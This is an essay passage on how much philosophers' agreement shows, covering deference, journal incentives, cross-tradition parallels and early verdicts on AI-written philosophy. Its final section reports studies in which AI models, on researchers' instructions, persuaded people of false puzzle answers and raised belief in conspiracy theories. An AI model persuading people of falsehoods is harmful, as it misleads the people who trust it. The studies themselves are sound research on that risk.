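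Philosophers' beliefs can hide deference that would show if they reported only what they conclude from the arguments. Suppose that 60 of 100 philosophers favour a view when they consider only the arguments, and the other 40 then adopt it because the majority does. A survey of their beliefs will find unanimity, but this will contain no more information than the original 60–40 split, and it will mislead anyone who takes it for 100 separate judgements. Dellsén defends a similar ideal in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, that experts should weigh the evidence for themselves.

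Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers what they "accept or lean towards". One respondent might report their own assessment of the arguments, while another might first adjust it to take account of what most colleagues think. The question does not distinguish these answers, but a future survey could ask for both. If the unadjusted answers were more evenly divided, some of the apparent agreement would be due to deference.

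Insulated reasoning is limited because people can set aside the fact that colleagues disagree but not their whole education. It also differs from defending a theory because its topic is fashionable, which Beebee says philosophers may do. Someone who reasons in Barnett's way still reports where the arguments lead them, while someone who picks a position because it will get published reports what editors want. Readers can't tell from a survey of articles which of these a philosopher has done.

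### Novelty within limits

Journals require a paper to make a new point, but the point can support a familiar conclusion. A physicalist, for example, can publish a new version of physicalism or a new reply to an old objection. Referees are usually specialists with positions of their own, and they may find a modest departure from familiar views interesting but a radical one absurd. Suppose a good paper defending a respectable view has a 10% chance of acceptance at each journal, and an equally good paper defending a disreputable one has a 2% chance. Young philosophers who need five publications to get a permanent job would have to make about 50 submissions if they defended respectable views and 250 if they defended disreputable ones, so most would sensibly stick to respectable views.

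If publishing works this way, philosophers will argue vigorously about details while leaving their shared assumptions almost untested, and journals will show as much disagreement as they do now. The field may have hundreds of critics, but the calculation with 30 critics will not apply to these assumptions because only a handful will attack them.

Patrons can have a similar effect. In 2010 the John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on religion and the "big questions", gave the philosopher Alfred Mele more than $4 million for a project on free will. Such a grant need not favour any answer, but it draws people towards some questions and away from others. Personal motives can instead increase disagreement among philosophers. Michael Huemer, a philosopher quoted in the blog post *Mike Huemer on disagreement*, counts bad motives among its causes.

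Researchers could learn a lot about whether the profession mainly rewards dissent or conformity by comparing what philosophers publish with what they say in confidence. Articles should show more disagreement than private opinions if the profession rewards dissent, and less if it rewards conformity. In the second case, some philosophers will also admit to doubts they have never published, as Maitland might have done.

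Tenure offers another test, because philosophers with permanent jobs have less to gain from pleasing referees. If they had been exaggerating their disagreements with the majority to get published, they should move towards it after getting tenure, and if they had been hiding their disagreements, they should move away from it. Researchers would need to compare them with philosophers of the same age who were still looking for permanent jobs, since people's views may change with age.

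Journals' own records could provide the most direct evidence. An editor could have readers rate the quality of submissions without knowing their conclusions, perhaps by judging only the clarity and validity of the arguments. The editor could then compare acceptance rates for papers of similar quality that support the majority view, disagree with it on details, or reject its basic assumptions. If referees favoured papers that disagreed on details but turned down those that challenged the assumptions, philosophers' agreement on those assumptions would deserve much less weight than their reputation for arguing about everything suggests.

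## Agreement across analytic, continental and non-Western philosophy

Agreement between traditions that had little contact should be stronger evidence of philosophical progress than agreement within one. Philosophers in twelfth-century India had different teachers from philosophers in modern Britain or America, wrote in another language and did not depend on English-language journals for their reputations. If most philosophers in both groups reached the same conclusion, the influence of teachers and journals could hardly explain it.

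Suppose a tradition has a 60% chance of accepting a claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The tradition's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and surveying more of its members adds little evidence if they share the same influences. But if four such traditions accept the claim independently, the ratio is 1.5^4, or about 5, which raises the claim's probability from 50% to about 84%.

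That calculation assumes that all four accept the same claim, that none learned it from another, and that no human bias affects them all.

### What the surveys leave out

The PhilPapers surveys provide almost no evidence about whether philosophers in different traditions agree. In 2020, 1,430 respondents called themselves analytic and 113 called themselves continental. Continental philosophy is a loose family of movements that grew mainly out of German and French philosophy after Kant. Only 37 respondents specialised in Asian philosophy and nine in African or Africana philosophy. When Bourget and Chalmers asked which dead philosophers respondents identified with, 238 chose Aristotle, 15 chose the Buddhist Nāgārjuna and seven chose Confucius.

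Adding questions from non-Western traditions may not be enough to make the survey global. When planning it, PhilPapers noted that many traditions outside the English-speaking world are so different that asking their members these questions would make no sense, so a truly global survey "would have to be a different sort of thing". If so, comparisons between traditions face the same problem, because philosophers who ask different questions neither agree nor disagree.

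In the survey, the 95 specialists in continental philosophy were more likely than their colleagues to be idealists (a correlation of 0.18) and less likely to accept scientific realism (−0.18) or physicalism (−0.15). These correlations look small partly because the group is small. For example, a correlation of 0.18 would result if 24% of continental specialists were idealists, compared with 5% of everyone else.

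Comparing the survey's analytic and continental respondents is a poor test of whether independent traditions agree. The two groups share a history from Plato to Kant, and everyone invited either worked in an English-speaking country or had published in English. People already drawn to idealism may choose to study continental philosophy. Still, the majority for scientific realism would probably have been smaller if more continental philosophers had taken part.

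### Buddhists, Hume and Parfit on the self

Most Buddhist philosophers deny that people have a lasting self. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue about two thousand years old, the monk Nāgasena compares a person to a chariot. "Chariot" is only a convenient name for wheels, an axle, a frame and other such parts in the right arrangement, and the chariot is neither any of these parts nor anything separate from them. Hume wrote in 1739 that when he looked inside himself he found only particular perceptions, never a self that had them. In 1984 the English philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's existence consists only in a body and a series of related physical and mental events.

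All of them reject a self over and above these events. Most analytic philosophers may agree, since only 15% of respondents in 2020 favoured the view that personal identity involves some further fact. But Buddhists and Parfit care about this for different reasons. Buddhists think that belief in a self causes suffering, and most believe in rebirth. Parfit thought that if he was right, we have less reason for special concern about our own future.

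Parfit had read Hume and cited Buddhist texts, so he did not reach his view independently. Hume may not have either. The psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out in 2009 that he wrote much of his book at La Flèche, a French town with a Jesuit college. Ippolito Desideri, a Jesuit who had studied Buddhism in Tibet, visited the college in 1727. Charles François Dolu, who had been on a mission to Siam, still lived there when Hume arrived in 1735. Gopnik showed that Hume could have heard about Buddhist ideas, but not that he did. He also had European sources, such as John Locke, who had argued that being the same person does not depend on having the same soul.

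Even if Hume and the Buddhists independently denied that there is a lasting self, the Buddhists were only one side of a dispute in India. Their rivals in the Nyāya school argued that nobody could recognise something they had seen before unless the same self was present both times. In Europe, Descartes and Thomas Reid also defended a lasting self. So philosophers in India and Europe had much the same disagreement, and Hume's agreement with the Buddhists is no more impressive than Reid's with Nyāya.

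Some matches between schools in different traditions are almost inevitable. If two traditions each contain five schools, and every school picks one of four answers at random, there is a more than 99% chance that the traditions will share at least one answer. A shared answer is much better evidence of progress if most philosophers in each tradition accept it.

### Mohists and utilitarians

The Mohists, followers of the fifth-century BCE Chinese philosopher Mozi, judged practices by whether they benefited everyone. They opposed lavish funerals and long mourning, for instance, because these made people poorer, kept the population down and disrupted government. Jeremy Bentham and other utilitarians judged practices similarly from the late eighteenth century. They are very unlikely to have learned this from the Mohists, whose movement had died out about two thousand years earlier and whose writings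 Europeans had not yet translated.

Bentham wanted to increase pleasure and reduce pain, while the Mohists wanted wealth, a large population and social order. They would disagree about a society that was rich, populous, orderly and miserable. They share the broader idea that the right practice is the one with the best consequences for everyone. This idea is substantive, because Confucians objected that people owe more to their parents than to strangers.

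It is also a minority view in analytic philosophy, and Confucians outlasted Mohists in China. The parallel suggests that people can arrive at this idea independently, which is only weak evidence that it is true.

### Lucky true beliefs in Indian philosophy

The closest parallel concerns Gettier's cases. Ganeri (2018), in *Epistemology from a Sanskritic Point of View*, describes several Indian examples. Śrīharṣa, a twelfth-century philosopher, imagined someone who mistakes mist on a distant mountain for smoke and infers that there is a fire, and there happens to be one. Śrīharṣa denied that this person has *pramā*, a Sanskrit term often translated as "knowledge". In an example from the Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara, someone mistakes black dust for a swarm of flies and correctly concludes that there is rotting meat.

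These cases closely resemble the stopped clock, and there is no sign that Gettier knew of them. Bimal Matilal, a scholar of Indian philosophy, was the first to point out the resemblance, in 1986. Tibetan philosophers also discussed such cases at length, but their tradition is not independent of the Indian one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tibetan Epistemology and Philosophy of Language*, Tibetan work on knowledge began with the reception of Indian Buddhist texts.

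The Indian philosophers drew different conclusions from their cases. Śrīharṣa wanted to show that nobody can define *pramā*. Gaṅgeśa, a fourteenth-century Nyāya philosopher, replied that truth is enough. On Ganeri's reading, a gambler who correctly guesses that a closed fist holds five shells has *pramā*, though a slight change in the situation would have destroyed it. *Gaṅgeśa on Epistemic Luck* (Das 2021) argues that Nyāya philosophers before Gaṅgeśa excluded lucky judgements, while those from Gaṅgeśa onwards accepted them. On the usual account, analytic philosophers moved in the opposite direction after Gettier.

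Gaṅgeśa and Gettier may not disagree, because "*pramā*" and "knowledge" differ in meaning. Das explains that *pramā* is a conscious event in which someone learns something. Knowledge can be a lasting state that a person has even while asleep. It can also come purely from memory, but *pramā* cannot. Ganeri adds that justification has no role in the Sanskrit account, and he considers it a peculiarity of how English speakers think about knowledge. Gaṅgeśa could therefore say that the gambler has *pramā* and still agree with Gettier that the gambler lacks knowledge.

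### Asking people around the world

Researchers can ask people from different cultures about the same case instead of comparing old texts. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that most Western students denied that the person in a Gettier case had knowledge, but only 43% of East Asian and 39% of South Asian students did. Many philosophers took this as a serious challenge to their reliance on intuitions. But each Asian group had just 23 people, all of whom read the case in English.

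Larger studies have found much more agreement. In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues gave 2,838 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages, a story about Paul, whose wife Mary has not come home. A hospital tells him that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, so he believes his wife is in hospital. The patient is another woman with the same name, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. The researchers analysed 2,230 people's answers, after excluding those who misunderstood the story or thought Paul's belief unjustified.

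Participants chose between saying that Paul knew his wife was in hospital and saying that he only thought he knew. At 23 of the 24 sites, a clear majority chose the second answer, usually between 70% and 90%. About three-quarters of the Nasa participants in Colombia, who live in a non-industrial society, chose it. The exception was a group of about 20 Bedouins in Israel, too small a sample to show much.

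The results varied much more when the researchers simply asked whether Paul knew. Most people in China, Brazil and Britain said no, most in France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon said yes, and about half the sites had no clear majority.

People sometimes say that someone "knew" something when they mean only that the person felt certain, so offering the contrast may give a better measure, but it may also encourage people to deny knowledge. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study of 245 people, gives some reassurance on the second point. Even with the contrasting answers, participants in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States were much more likely to deny knowledge in Gettier cases than in an ordinary case of a man looking at a red table in good light.

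Translation was a problem in that study too. Most of the Indian participants, who answered in Bengali, said yes to the simple question. The researchers suspect that the Bengali word for "know" can also mean "believe". Ganeri similarly warns that the Sanskrit word *jñāna*, which modern Indian languages have inherited, often means any cognition, true or false.

The most recent large study, *Registered Replication Report*, covered 4,724 people in 19 regions. Participants were 1.86 times as likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases as in Gettier cases, but the size of the difference depended on the story. Some cultural differences also remain. *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, by Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, compared cases in which the evidence is genuine with cases in which it only seems genuine. Some of the results do not fit the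 idea that this distinction affects Americans and Indians in the same way.

### Intuitions and arguments

These experiments show that philosophers did not invent the Gettier intuition, so their agreement about such cases is probably not just a product of their training. But people who share an intuition may still accept different theories of knowledge. The participants also spent only a few minutes on the story and heard no objections to their answers, whereas philosophers who agree after a long argument at least hold a view that others have tried and failed to refute.

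Careful thought might strengthen the intuition. In the 24-site study, people who did well on puzzles with tempting wrong answers were more likely to deny that Paul knew. Machery and colleagues conclude that people who say he knew are making a mistake they would correct on reflection.

Ganeri describes an expert who reflected and reached a different verdict. Researchers translated several modern cases, including Gettier's, into Sanskrit for Viśvabandhu Bhaṭṭācārya, a traditional scholar with no training in Western philosophy. He said that every true judgement in these cases was *pramā*. But he was answering a question about *pramā*, not knowledge. He had also spent his life studying Gaṅgeśa's tradition, so his answers may reflect his training, as Cohen's did at Oxford.

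### Who chooses the parallels

Scholars who compare traditions usually know the modern view before they look for an older one that resembles it. *The Inclusion Problem in Epistemology* (Blog of the APA, 2016) gives an example. In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. The philosopher Jaysankar Shaw argues that Nyāya philosophers such as Udayana would call Smith's conclusion false, so it could not be knowledge. But Shaw is extending their ideas to a problem they never encountered, so we can't count this as Udayana's own judgment.

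Even experts on a single author may disagree about which side he was on. Das discusses a case in which a hidden parrot, stringing words together at random, says that there is a pot in the next room, and there is one. Two earlier scholars thought that Gaṅgeśa would deny *pramā* to a listener who believes the parrot, but Das argues that they are wrong. It would be fairer to list each tradition's main questions before looking for matches, and to count the failed matches as well as the successful ones.

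### A bias that all human beings share

Philosophical traditions that never had contact may still agree because their members share a human psychology. Machery and colleagues suggest that the Gettier intuition may reflect an innate way of thinking about knowledge. If so, people at 24 sites may agree because of that single cause.

This is less worrying if the question is what people mean by "knowledge", since their use of the word is part of the evidence for its meaning. It matters much more for questions about what exists. People in most societies have believed in gods or spirits, and Udayana in India and Aquinas in Europe both argued for a creator. Atheists usually explain this agreement by a human tendency to see purposes everywhere. Those who do cannot treat worldwide agreement on another question as strong evidence without asking whether a similar tendency explains it.

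Even a modest chance of such a bias greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some bias makes every tradition accept a claim, whether or not it is true. Otherwise, each tradition has a 60% chance of accepting it if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false, as before. The chance that all four traditions accept it is then:

- if it is true: 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.6^4) ≈ 0.30
- if it is false: 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.4^4) ≈ 0.22

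The likelihood ratio is about 1.4 instead of 5. With ten unanimous traditions it would be about 1.02, because bias would be by far the most likely explanation of their agreement.

### Lasting disagreement between traditions

On the same assumptions, a claim has better evidence if three traditions accept it and one rejects it than if all four accept it, because the dissent rules out a bias that affects everyone. With a three-to-one split, the likelihood ratio is 1.5^2, or 2.25. If two traditions accept the claim and two reject it, the ratio is 1. A survey of only one tradition would miss these disagreements, however many of its members it included.

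Disagreement can also expose influences that nobody within a tradition would notice. For example, in 2004 Machery and three colleagues found that American students were more likely than students in Hong Kong to agree with Kripke that, in his case of Gödel and Schmidt, the name "Gödel" would refer to Gödel, not Schmidt. According to *Gettier Across Cultures*, there is now robust evidence that intuitions about this case vary between cultures.

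The students in Hong Kong may have understood the question differently, or names may work differently in their languages. But if neither explanation is right, philosophers who reject descriptive theories of names because of this case need a reason to trust their own intuition over the opposite one. Agreement from most of their colleagues is a poor reason, since most of those colleagues learned philosophy in the same tradition.

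## How philosophers have judged AI-written philosophy so far

AI systems learned from the writings of philosophers of many periods and places, so their agreement with those philosophers is hardly independent evidence. They might still produce good philosophy, and philosophers have begun to judge whether they do. There is little evidence yet about their answers to big questions. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, knows of no well-documented case in which an AI system has solved a philosophical problem. Most of the evidence concerns whether philosophers publish or praise AI-written work, which they can do without accepting its conclusions.

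### AI-assisted writing in published papers

Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, used a program called MELD to look for AI-generated text. MELD scores each small piece of a text by how closely it resembles the typical AI and human writing that the program learned from. Noichl set the threshold so that MELD would flag only 1% of material from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of it older than ChatGPT. On its developers' own test texts, MELD catches 99.7% of AI writing at that error rate. If both rates hold for philosophy, a result of 12% implies a true share of about 11%:

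(0.12 − 0.01) ÷ (0.997 − 0.01) ≈ 0.11

In *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), a version of the same study on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Noichl notes that the figure depends on the detector and the threshold. Noichl collected 568 papers from two respected journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and almost 35,000 from two online archives. At least 95% of the 11,954 published papers used for the estimate therefore came from the archives, so it may not hold for leading journals.

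The estimate covers any text that an AI model generated or processed. A paper that a philosopher wrote in Korean and had an AI system translate would count just as much as one that the system wrote entirely, so we can't tell how many of the arguments came from AI. The figure is not unusually high by academic standards. Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, reports that three economists found AI writing in 29% of American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026.

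Referees presumably approved many of these papers without knowing that AI had helped. This would be a useful blind test if the authors said what the AI had contributed, but Michele Loi argues in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) that the damage to their reputations discourages philosophers from disclosing such help.

### What 16 philosophers said and how they rated AI's work

Yibo Meng and three colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years, interviewing them and asking them to rate philosophical responses without knowing who or what had written them. According to Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, the participants at first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally criticised it on principle. They increasingly recognised its formal competence but narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking, tying it to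 understanding, having a body and taking responsibility.

In blind ratings they were more generous, crediting AI responses with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers. Meng and colleagues call this a failure to adjust expectations as the technology improved. Weinberg suggests that some of it may come from participants defensively changing their standards, though Meng and colleagues also allow that the study prompted participants to think harder about what they value in philosophy.

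The interviews and the ratings need not conflict, because someone can find an argument original and still believe that the system that produced it understood nothing. The blind ratings are better evidence of the quality of AI's work, because prejudice for or against AI could not easily affect them. But they are weak evidence about truth, since a false theory can be more original than a true one. The sample is also tiny. Even if 11 of the 16 had preferred AI's responses, the share of all philosophers who would prefer them could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 89%.

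### A contest for AI-written essays

Goodsell and Thornley, two philosophers at the National University of Singapore, launched a more public test in the late summer of 2026. Their *AI Philosophy Competition* invited people to submit up to three essays each on any philosophical topic. AI had to generate most of each essay, but entrants could guide it and had to explain how they produced the essay. The judges include Chalmers, the decision theorist Kenny Easwaran and the ethicist Hilary Greaves. The best three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 will go to creative methods. Entries closed on 31 October, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

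In Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), the philosopher Brian Leiter calls the judges good but notes that many work in technical areas, where one might expect AI to do better. If they admire an essay in formal epistemology, which uses mathematics to study rational belief, that will not show that AI can write well about friendship or art.

The contest has other limits as a test. The judges will know that every essay is mainly AI's work, and the announced rules do not provide for human essays to compare with the entries. A winning essay may also be far better than AI's usual work. Suppose each essay has only a 2% chance of being good enough for a leading journal. Among 100 essays, the chance that at least one is good enough is:

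1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

That would still be an achievement, because a philosopher who can recognise the one good essay can discard the other 99. But someone who asks an AI a single question gets an ordinary answer rather than the best of 100.

Researchers can also test AI systems as judges. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes a collection of philosophical arguments with ratings of their quality. The researchers found that newer and larger models generally judged the arguments better, despite their worry that companies' safety training might make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. Some models still made mistakes that careful prompting only partly prevented. However, a model scores well on such a test by agreeing with the ratings, including any that are wrong.

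### An experiment at *Philosophy & Public Affairs*

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Anthropic's model Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis. He explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he worked with Claude as a "heavy-handed supervisor" might with a doctoral student, narrowing the topic, developing some of the arguments, correcting errors and editing some of the prose. The article lists him as its only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgements. Svensson (2026) reports in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* that the journal's publisher, Wiley, does not allow AI systems to be listed as authors.

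The editors wanted to start a debate. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, quotes the journal's editor as saying that readers' arguments might shape the journal's future policy on disclosing help from AI. Goldstein wanted to "discover new, important truths", and he thinks using AI well helps people discover more of them.

His account of the project soon drew more than 340 comments. Some philosophers agreed with him that if philosophy aims at truth and AI can help find it, philosophers should use AI more. Svensson describes others as angry enough to want to resign, move to the forest and write slowly with pen and paper. Many complained that the article was wordy and clumsy, which Svensson thinks is an old problem in philosophy.

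The philosopher Daniel Kaufman objects to Goldstein's aim itself. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), he argues that philosophers have disagreed about every significant subject for millennia and will never accumulate agreed truths. He thinks philosophy is closer to literature than to science, so it matters whose voice and experience a work expresses. One reader gives the familiar reply that settled questions, such as whether matter consists of atoms, stop counting as philosophy. Another suggests that philosophers accumulate humbler results, such as knowledge of which arguments fail and why. On that view, AI could be very useful, because much of the work is trying one objection after another until one succeeds.

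Before the end of August, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* decided to ban AI-authored content. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, explains in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* that journals both spread knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that people have many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to show their talent. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reports that the journal *Ethics* already refused AI-authored submissions because AI tools cannot take responsibility for their work. Neither reason depends on whether AI's philosophy is any good, so these bans are not evidence that philosophers judged it to be bad. Other journals may soon adopt or reject similar policies, and editors of about ten of them plan to discuss a common response at a conference in New York in April 2027, as Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating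 the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research*.

The article's acceptance is only modest evidence that AI can do philosophy well. It suggests that Claude can write a publishable article under close supervision, although the editors' wish for a debate may have helped the article get accepted. Because the thesis was Goldstein's, we can learn almost nothing from this case about whether philosophers would accept a position that an AI system reached by itself.

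### An early test with Daniel Dennett

The best-known earlier experiment was narrower. Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues further trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to Dennett and to the model, then asked people to pick Dennett's answer to each from a set of five. Experts on his work chose correctly about half the time, which was above the 20% expected from guessing but much lower than the researchers had predicted. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of AI's uses in research, cites this and similar work as showing that language models can produce texts comparable to those of professional philosophers.

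That conclusion is too strong. The experiment tested whether the model could sound like Dennett in short answers, and someone can imitate a philosopher's style and favourite claims without reasoning well. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models, so the result is a poor guide to what they can do.

### Approving a paper and accepting its thesis

None of these tests directly measures whether an AI system's arguments convinced philosophers. Referees recommend a paper if they think it is good, which usually means original, clear and well argued. They often reject the thesis of a paper they recommend, just as van Inwagen admired Lewis's defence of compatibilism but rejected it. Editors see no contradiction in publishing papers for and against physicalism, sometimes in the same issue.

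A referee's approval can therefore be strong evidence that a paper is good and almost no evidence that its thesis is true. Suppose referees accept 30% of good papers and 3% of poor ones. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a paper is good by 10. Suppose also that true theses are slightly easier to defend well, so that 22% of papers with true theses are good, compared with 20% of papers with false ones. The chance of acceptance is:

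- if the thesis is true: (0.22 × 0.30) + (0.78 × 0.03) ≈ 0.089
- if it is false: (0.20 × 0.30) + (0.80 × 0.03) = 0.084

The likelihood ratio for the thesis is about 1.06. So if an AI system published 50 articles in favour of free will in the best journals, we would have good reason to think it writes well but little reason to change our minds about free will. An editor who wanted to know whether the referees believed a thesis would have to ask them that separately.

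Referees who approve of a paper are more likely to accept its main claim when that claim is easy to check. Gettier's paper, for example, is little more than two counterexamples, so a referee who thought both failed could hardly approve of it. If an AI system produced a new counterexample to a popular theory and referees approved of the paper, they would probably also accept that the theory had a serious problem.

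In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), Schwitzgebel argues that expert authorship is evidence that a text's view is worth thinking about, and that AI authorship of the same text would be weaker evidence. Publication in a good journal adds to this evidence, because it shows that several experts thought the text worth their time. This is a sensible reason to care who wrote a paper when there are too many to read, but it matters much less to someone who has read the paper and can weigh its arguments.

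### Why mathematicians do not need a vote

Mathematicians can judge AI's work without polling one another. Proof-checking programs such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to trust the prover or share its intuitions. When OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, the controversy Svensson describes was about credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with ChatGPT, and said the company might have been able to see his unfinished work.

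Philosophers can use proof checkers too, but only to test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, Lean could confirm that a version of the argument from evil is valid, but it could also confirm that a believer's reply is valid: a perfect god would allow suffering only for a good reason, such a god exists, and therefore all suffering has a good reason.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog considers the difficulty of verifying answers the biggest part of the challenge in building AI that is good at philosophy. People generally cannot tell whether a philosophical answer is right, so it is unclear how an AI system could learn to find the right ones. Developers can reward a model for each proof that a checker accepts, but if they reward it for philosophical essays that people like, it may simply learn to write essays that people like.

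### Plans for philosophical AI

Strohmaier, who works on both AI and philosophy at the University of Cambridge, thinks AI systems' prose is often atrocious and their insights minor, but he expects them to drive much philosophical research because of the scale at which they could work. Answering one question in metaphysics may also require answers from the study of language, knowledge or physics, and AI systems could search all these debates at once. They could also formalize published theories and look for counterexamples by the thousand. Those who could pay for more computing power would get better results, so philosophy would become what he calls a "capital-intensive discipline".

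He thinks this will work best in fields such as decision theory and formal epistemology, where people can verify results. In other fields, he expects AI to show which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium", partly by combining judgements from philosophers' writings. The first proposal is more convincing, because a counterexample is just as good whoever finds it. The second would carry over the faults of the literature, including any tendency to make philosophers seem more divided than they are.

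Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros have built a prototype of a more ambitious system, Pensatura. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) describes its goal as "philosophy on demand", produced quickly enough to guide important decisions. An AI laboratory might ask how much authority to give a research system that helped design its own tests. Pensatura divides such a question among many AI tasks, which look up sources, construct arguments and raise objections. It stores each argument as a set of premises and a separate claim about how well they support the conclusion, and later work can challenge any of these parts. It uses Lean to check arguments formally and has a way to assign probabilities. It processes about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day.

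Clay wants a standard high enough to challenge the best philosophers working on a question, and eventually more depth and breadth than any human team could sustain. It is still unclear how anyone would tell whether Pensatura had met this standard, and Clay asks philosophers to help work that out. Splitting arguments into parts should help, because a specialist could examine one premise without mastering the rest. But if an answer depends on 20 independent premises and specialists are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 36% sure that all 20 are true.

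## Telling philosophers' own judgement of AI arguments from deference

If most philosophers came to accept an AI system's answer to a big question, their agreement would be a check on the system only if enough of them had judged the answer for themselves.

### What deference does to the evidence

Suppose that each philosopher on a panel, judging independently, accepts true and false claims at the rates used earlier, 70% and 40%, which give a likelihood ratio of 1.75. Now an AI system defends a claim. Half the members accept whatever the system says, and the rest go on judging for themselves. The chance that a member accepts the claim is:

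- if it is true: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.85
- if it is false: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.70

The ratio falls to about 1.21. If 80% of the members defer, the chances are 94% and 88%, and the ratio is about 1.07. If everyone defers, the ratio is 1. Deference therefore makes agreement weaker evidence even though the agreement looks stronger.

A survey alone can't show how many philosophers deferred. If 85% of a large panel accept the claim, it may be true and half the panel deferred, or it may be false and three-quarters deferred, since 0.75 + (0.25 × 0.4) is also 0.85.

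It may still be reasonable for someone with no time to study a question to defer to a reliable system. If a system defends 90% of the true claims it considers and 10% of the false ones, its support raises a claim's probability from 50% to 90%. But if 1,000 philosophers accept the claim only because the system defends it, the probability is still 90%. A single philosopher who judges as well as the panel's independent members, and who doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the system, would add more evidence than all 1,000. Their acceptance would raise the probability to about 94%, and their rejection would lower it to about 82%.

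### Three routes to agreement

When philosophers evaluate an AI system's argument themselves, their acceptance is evidence just as it would be for a colleague's argument, because they would have rejected the argument if they had found a bad step. If they accept the conclusion only because the system produced it, their acceptance adds no evidence beyond the system's own reliability.

The remaining route is easy to mistake for weighing the argument. A system that immediately answers every doubt with an apt example may convince philosophers who would have found its case for the opposite view just as convincing. They accept whichever view the system defends, so they affect the calculation exactly as deferrers do. But they remember considering reasons, and would sincerely deny having deferred if asked.

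People can also accept a conclusion and reject the reasons for it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas. One adviser recommended the decision that fitted the participant's values but gave other reasons, one appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision, and one matched the participant's values in both its decision and its reasons. Participants most often chose to ask the adviser that shared their values but not their decision (40% of choices). A survey that recorded only whether philosophers accepted an AI's conclusion would not show whether they also accepted its reasons.

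### Persuasion that works for false claims

The most direct evidence about persuasive skill comes from questions with known answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 puzzles about physics, logic, probability and general facts. The students then discussed five of the puzzles with GPT-4.5, which tried to persuade them of an answer the researchers had assigned. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the model always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded 76% of students when it argued for a true answer and 82% when it argued for a false one. If we treat these as the chances of accepting a true and a false answer, the likelihood ratio is about 0.93, which is indistinguishable from 1 in a sample of about 120 students.

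The student had felt unsure about that last puzzle. In the first conversation, about a puzzle the student had answered confidently, the model succeeded 81% of the time with the truth and 61% with a falsehood, though this difference could be due to chance. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found an advantage for truth only among people who were already very confident. Specialists may therefore be harder to mislead than philosophers reading outside their own area, if the specialists' confidence comes from knowledge.

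AI can be about as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as when arguing against them, on topics people care about. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a model. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 people, a model arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. Automated fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as better than those against them.

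The model had some advantages when it argued for the truth. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, its case for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points, while its case against them still lowered belief by 11.0. Philosophers could hardly rely on the same safeguard, because nobody can look up whether free will requires the ability to do otherwise, whereas a fact-checker can find out whether a government document exists.

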